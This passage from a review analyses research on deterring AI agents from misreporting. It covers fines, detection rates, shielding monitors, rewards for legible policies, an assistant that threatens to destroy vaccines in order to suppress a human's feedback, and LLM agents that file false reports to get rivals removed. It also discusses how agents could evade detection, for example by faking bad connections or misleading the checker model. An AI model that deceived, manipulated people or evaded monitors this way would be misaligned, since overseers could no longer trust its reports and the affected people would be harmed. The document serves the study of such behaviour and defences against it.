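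The paper's limit on the gain from misreporting looks too low for some markets. Under these payments, an agent's gain from a false bid equals the amount the bid adds to the total value of the allocation. An imperfect market can fall short of the best total by up to $1-\alpha$ of that total, which may be far more than $1-\alpha$ of one agent's contribution. If the best total is 500, a false bid that leads the market to the best allocation gains the agent 50, and the fine would have to exceed 250. The paper supports its smaller limit with a one-sentence proof.

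The fine could make learning agents truthful in a simulated market. With the fine held fixed, more than 90% of behaviour was truthful when $\alpha$ was 0.8 or higher, but agents learned profitable misreports when $\alpha$ was 0.6 or lower. Near the boundary between these outcomes, halving the fine let misreporting persist, and doubling it reliably produced truthful bids.

The simulated operator compared each bid with the agent's true valuation, which a real operator could not do. It ignored gaps smaller than a tolerance, so agents could misreport by that much without being fined. The smallest effective fine fell as the tolerance rose, which Shao and colleagues attribute to fewer false alarms. Another reason may be that agents have less to gain from large lies when small ones go unpunished. If distorting the thermometer carried no other penalty, A would gain 4 points by lowering it 2 degrees.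 If the first half degree goes unpunished, lowering it the rest of the way adds only 2.25 points.

### When agents can avoid detection

The theorem assumes that agents can't affect $\rho$. But Shao and colleagues explain that detection becomes less reliable when wireless connections drop data. An agent might be able to fake a bad connection. If this cuts the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.1, a fine of 50 costs a liar only 5 on average. A lie worth 10 is then profitable again, and the operator has to raise the fine above 100 to deter it.

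More generally, if an agent pays $h$ to lower the chance of detection to $\rho'$, the fine must exceed $(10-h)/\rho'$. If it can make detection impossible for less than 10, no fine will deter it. The fine then gives the agent a reason to distort a second signal, the evidence of its own lie. The published experiments vary the fine, the tolerance and $\alpha$ but not the chance of detection, so they don't show what learning agents do in this case. An experimenter could add an action that lowers $\rho$ and see whether agents learn to use it.

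Larger fines also hurt honest agents when the detector makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags honest reports with probability $a$, an honest agent pays $a\Pi$ on average, so the deterrent is only $(\rho - a)\Pi$. Song and colleagues use this formula to calculate the deposit a landowner would have to forfeit if the market used the more accurate weighted mean instead of the regression. With a 5% false-alarm rate, their detector catches a manipulation worth \$483 only 7.7% of the time. Deterring it would require a deposit of \$17,785 on a plot that earns an honest landowner \$4,269. The detector catches the largest manipulation they consider 29.4% of the time, but the deposit must still be about four times the gain.

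### Taking away the gain

A designer can also change the reward so that agents gain nothing by deceiving. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes two methods and tests them on two simple games. One removes the causal paths through which deception increases reward. For the thermometer, this would mean computing A's penalty as though B had never seen the altered reading. A would then lose 4 for the cold room whatever it did to the thermometer, and any distortion would only add to the loss. This method requires the designer to know what B would have done without the altered reading, and it would also remove A's reason to send B useful signals.

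The other method, shielding, monitors the agent's policy and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe reference policy. For A, a safe policy would leave the thermometer alone. In more complicated settings, the designer has to find both a monitor that recognises deceptive policies and a reference policy that performs the task acceptably.

### Rewarding behaviour that others can read

A designer can reward an agent for making its state easy to infer, rather than punish it for false signals. *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (Enriquez Fernandez and Bird, 2026) tests this approach with a simulated aircraft that has to stay near a point on the ground. The aircraft's reward is highest directly above the point and falls with distance, much like a deviation penalty. A second program, the estimator, receives only the aircraft's steering commands and must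 estimate its position and velocity from them.

The estimator uses the aircraft's known policy and dynamics to predict the next steering command from its current estimate, then corrects that estimate using the difference between the predicted and actual commands. This can fail when the aircraft flies a steady circle around the target, because the steering command is the same at every point on the circle.

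Enriquez Fernandez and Bird trained one policy on the task reward alone and another with an added reward for the estimator's accuracy. They tested each in 14,500 simulated flights. The table shows position errors after 200 seconds.

| | Task reward only | With reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all flights | 274 m | 12 m |
| Average error, without lost task-only flights | 22 m | 12 m |
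| Median error, without lost task-only flights | 3.9 m | 1.3 m |
| Task reward at the 80th percentile | 80.1 | 79.1 |

The estimator lost track of the aircraft in 32% of the task-only flights, which explains most of the difference in the first row. The improvement lowered the task reward at the 80th percentile by about 1%, though training took more than twice as many episodes. The policy that was easier to read still flew roughly in a circle, but in the example flight its centre had moved slightly to one side of the target.

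The aircraft had no reason to mislead the estimator, so the experiment doesn't test whether this reward prevents manipulation. Judging by the thermometer model, that probably depends on the receiver. Suppose A also loses $k$ times the squared error in B's estimate of the temperature. If B trusts the reading, this loss works like an extra penalty on distortion, and A's best distortion is $2/(1+c+k)$. With $c = 1$, adding the loss with $k = 2$ reduces the distortion from 1 degree to half a degree.

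If B learns to correct the reading, however, its estimate is accurate at the signal-jamming equilibrium. A small change in distortion then adds almost nothing to the squared error, so the extra penalty has no effect and A still distorts by $2/c$. Similarly, the aircraft's estimator knows the policy and can correct for any predictable oddity in the steering. Rewarding the estimator's accuracy is useful because it makes the aircraft decodable, but it doesn't require any signal to be true at face value.

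The method also depends on the receiver having the current policy. If an aircraft kept training after sharing its policy, its behavior could diverge from the policy the estimator uses, and an aircraft that benefits from misleading the estimator could learn to exploit the difference.

### Assuming that other people want similar things

An agent may also have less reason to manipulate a signal if it can learn something from it. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, apply this idea to AI assistants that learn what their users want. They imagine two teams, each with one human and one assistant, making two types of vaccine. A human who gives weight $\theta$ to type 1 values the result at

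$$R = \theta N_1 + (1-\theta)N_2$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers made. The humans say which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each.

One assistant, the manipulator, can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's human withholds an honest answer. That human's best response is to give in, so the other assistant never learns what the human wants. The manipulator thus corrupts a signal that another agent relies on, without sending a false message.

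The proposed remedy is the Shared Value Prior, which makes the manipulator assume that the two humans' values of $\theta$ differ by less than a small number $\varepsilon$. The values of the options explain why this helps. Ninety of type 1 are worth $90\theta$, ninety of type 2 are worth $90(1-\theta)$, and the mixture is always worth 50, so the mixture is best when $\theta$ is between 4/9 and 5/9, or within 1/18 of one half.

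Now let $\varepsilon$ be 1/18 and suppose the humans name different types. One value of $\theta$ is above one half and the other below it, and they are less than 1/18 apart, so both lie in the range where the mixture is best. If $\theta$ is 0.52 for the manipulator's human and 0.48 for the other, the manipulator's human values 90 of type 1 at 46.8 and the mixture at 50. The manipulator can learn from the other human's honest answer that it should make the mixture, so it gains more by hearing that answer than by suppressing it.

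The advantage is at most 5 points in this game, so any other benefit from the threat could outweigh it. The assumption may also be wrong. If the manipulator's human has a $\theta$ of 0.8 and the other human has 0.2, the manipulator's human would get 72 points from 90 of type 1 but only 50 from the mixture. A designer whose user lost 22 points this way would have a reason to remove the prior, although Ward and colleagues argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt it because it helps assistants learn.

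Ward (2022), in a longer informal account with the same title, adds that manipulation can make it impossible to infer a person's preferences from their behavior. This happens when the manipulator can make anyone behave in any way and doesn't care who behaves in which way. An observer who merely suspects such manipulation faces the same problem.

In a comment on that account, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that the remedy is temporary at best. Once the assistant has learned as much as it can about its own reward, it has nothing more to learn from other people's choices and can start manipulating them. Ward agrees this is a problem and suggests keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, perhaps by modelling preferences as changing over time. He isn't sure he endorses the prior, but thinks assumptions that encourage cooperation are the right type of solution. The objection applies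 from the start to an agent like A, whose reward fixes its target at 22 degrees.

### Asking other agents to report violations

A platform with many agents may not be able to check every signal itself. It can ask agents to report one another, but a report is also a signal, and an agent can gain by falsifying it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this with language-model agents in three simulated settings:

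- *Social*: marketing agents compete for users' votes.
- *Chatbot*: chatbot services compete for users' preference.
- *Fishing*: agents catch fish from a shared stock, which collapses if they take too much.

Each setting had rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Half the agents were well behaved. The others behaved badly, either because they were prompted to or because they had been fine-tuned on unrelated harmful data, such as bad medical advice and insecure code.

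At first, any report removed the reported agent from the simulation. The fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports in the social and chatbot settings, although nobody had trained or told them to, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. The same models' reports were mostly accurate in the fishing setting. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that accurate reporting was in the agents' interest there, since removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for the rest, whereas removing any competitor helps in the other settings. When bad agents were prompted to win aggressively, they filed false reports in fishing too, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

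Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other ways of handling reports:

- *Checked*: a small language model checks each report before the platform removes anyone.
- *Backfire*: the platform also removes an agent whose report fails the check.
- *RepVote*: each agent has a reputation based on its past reports, and a check takes place only when the combined reputation of those reporting an agent is high enough.
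- *EscRepVote*: the same, but each false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the last.

The table shows how well each method removed bad agents rather than good ones. A score of 1 is no better than chance. "Told" means the prompt explicitly instructed bad agents to abuse the reporting system.

| Method | Social: fine-tuned | Social: told | Chatbot: fine-tuned | Chatbot: told | Fishing: fine-tuned | Fishing: told |
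|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

Backfire works very well against agents that constantly file false reports, because they soon get themselves removed. Against the fine-tuned chatbot agents it does worse than chance, because both good agents and the checker sometimes make mistakes. EscRepVote rarely scores highest but is more dependable. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent that Ye and Steinhardt tested, including six that the table leaves out. It also used less checking than Checked in eight of them.

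The escalating penalty is a defence against agents that build up trust with accurate reports and then spend it on false ones. An agent with $v$ confirmed and $f$ rejected reports has the reputation

$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+k\,(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

where $k$ sets the size of the penalty. RepVote simply has $f$ in place of the last term. An agent that files 50 true and 50 false reports keeps a reputation of 0.50 under RepVote, but with $k = 3$ it falls to 0.01 under EscRepVote.

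This patient strategy is still a prediction, because none of the agents were trained against the system they were in. They saw feedback from only their five most recent rounds, and each simulation lasted 15 rounds. Ye and Steinhardt also point out that a sophisticated agent could target the language model that checks the reports, which their tests don't cover. $\rho$ would then fall because the agent had misled the checker.

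Over longer periods, the formula would silence honest agents too. With $k = 3$, an agent whose reports are right 90% of the time has a reputation of 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000, because the penalties keep growing while the credit for each accurate report stays the same. Letting old mistakes expire would fix this, but it would also let a liar recover its reputation by waiting.
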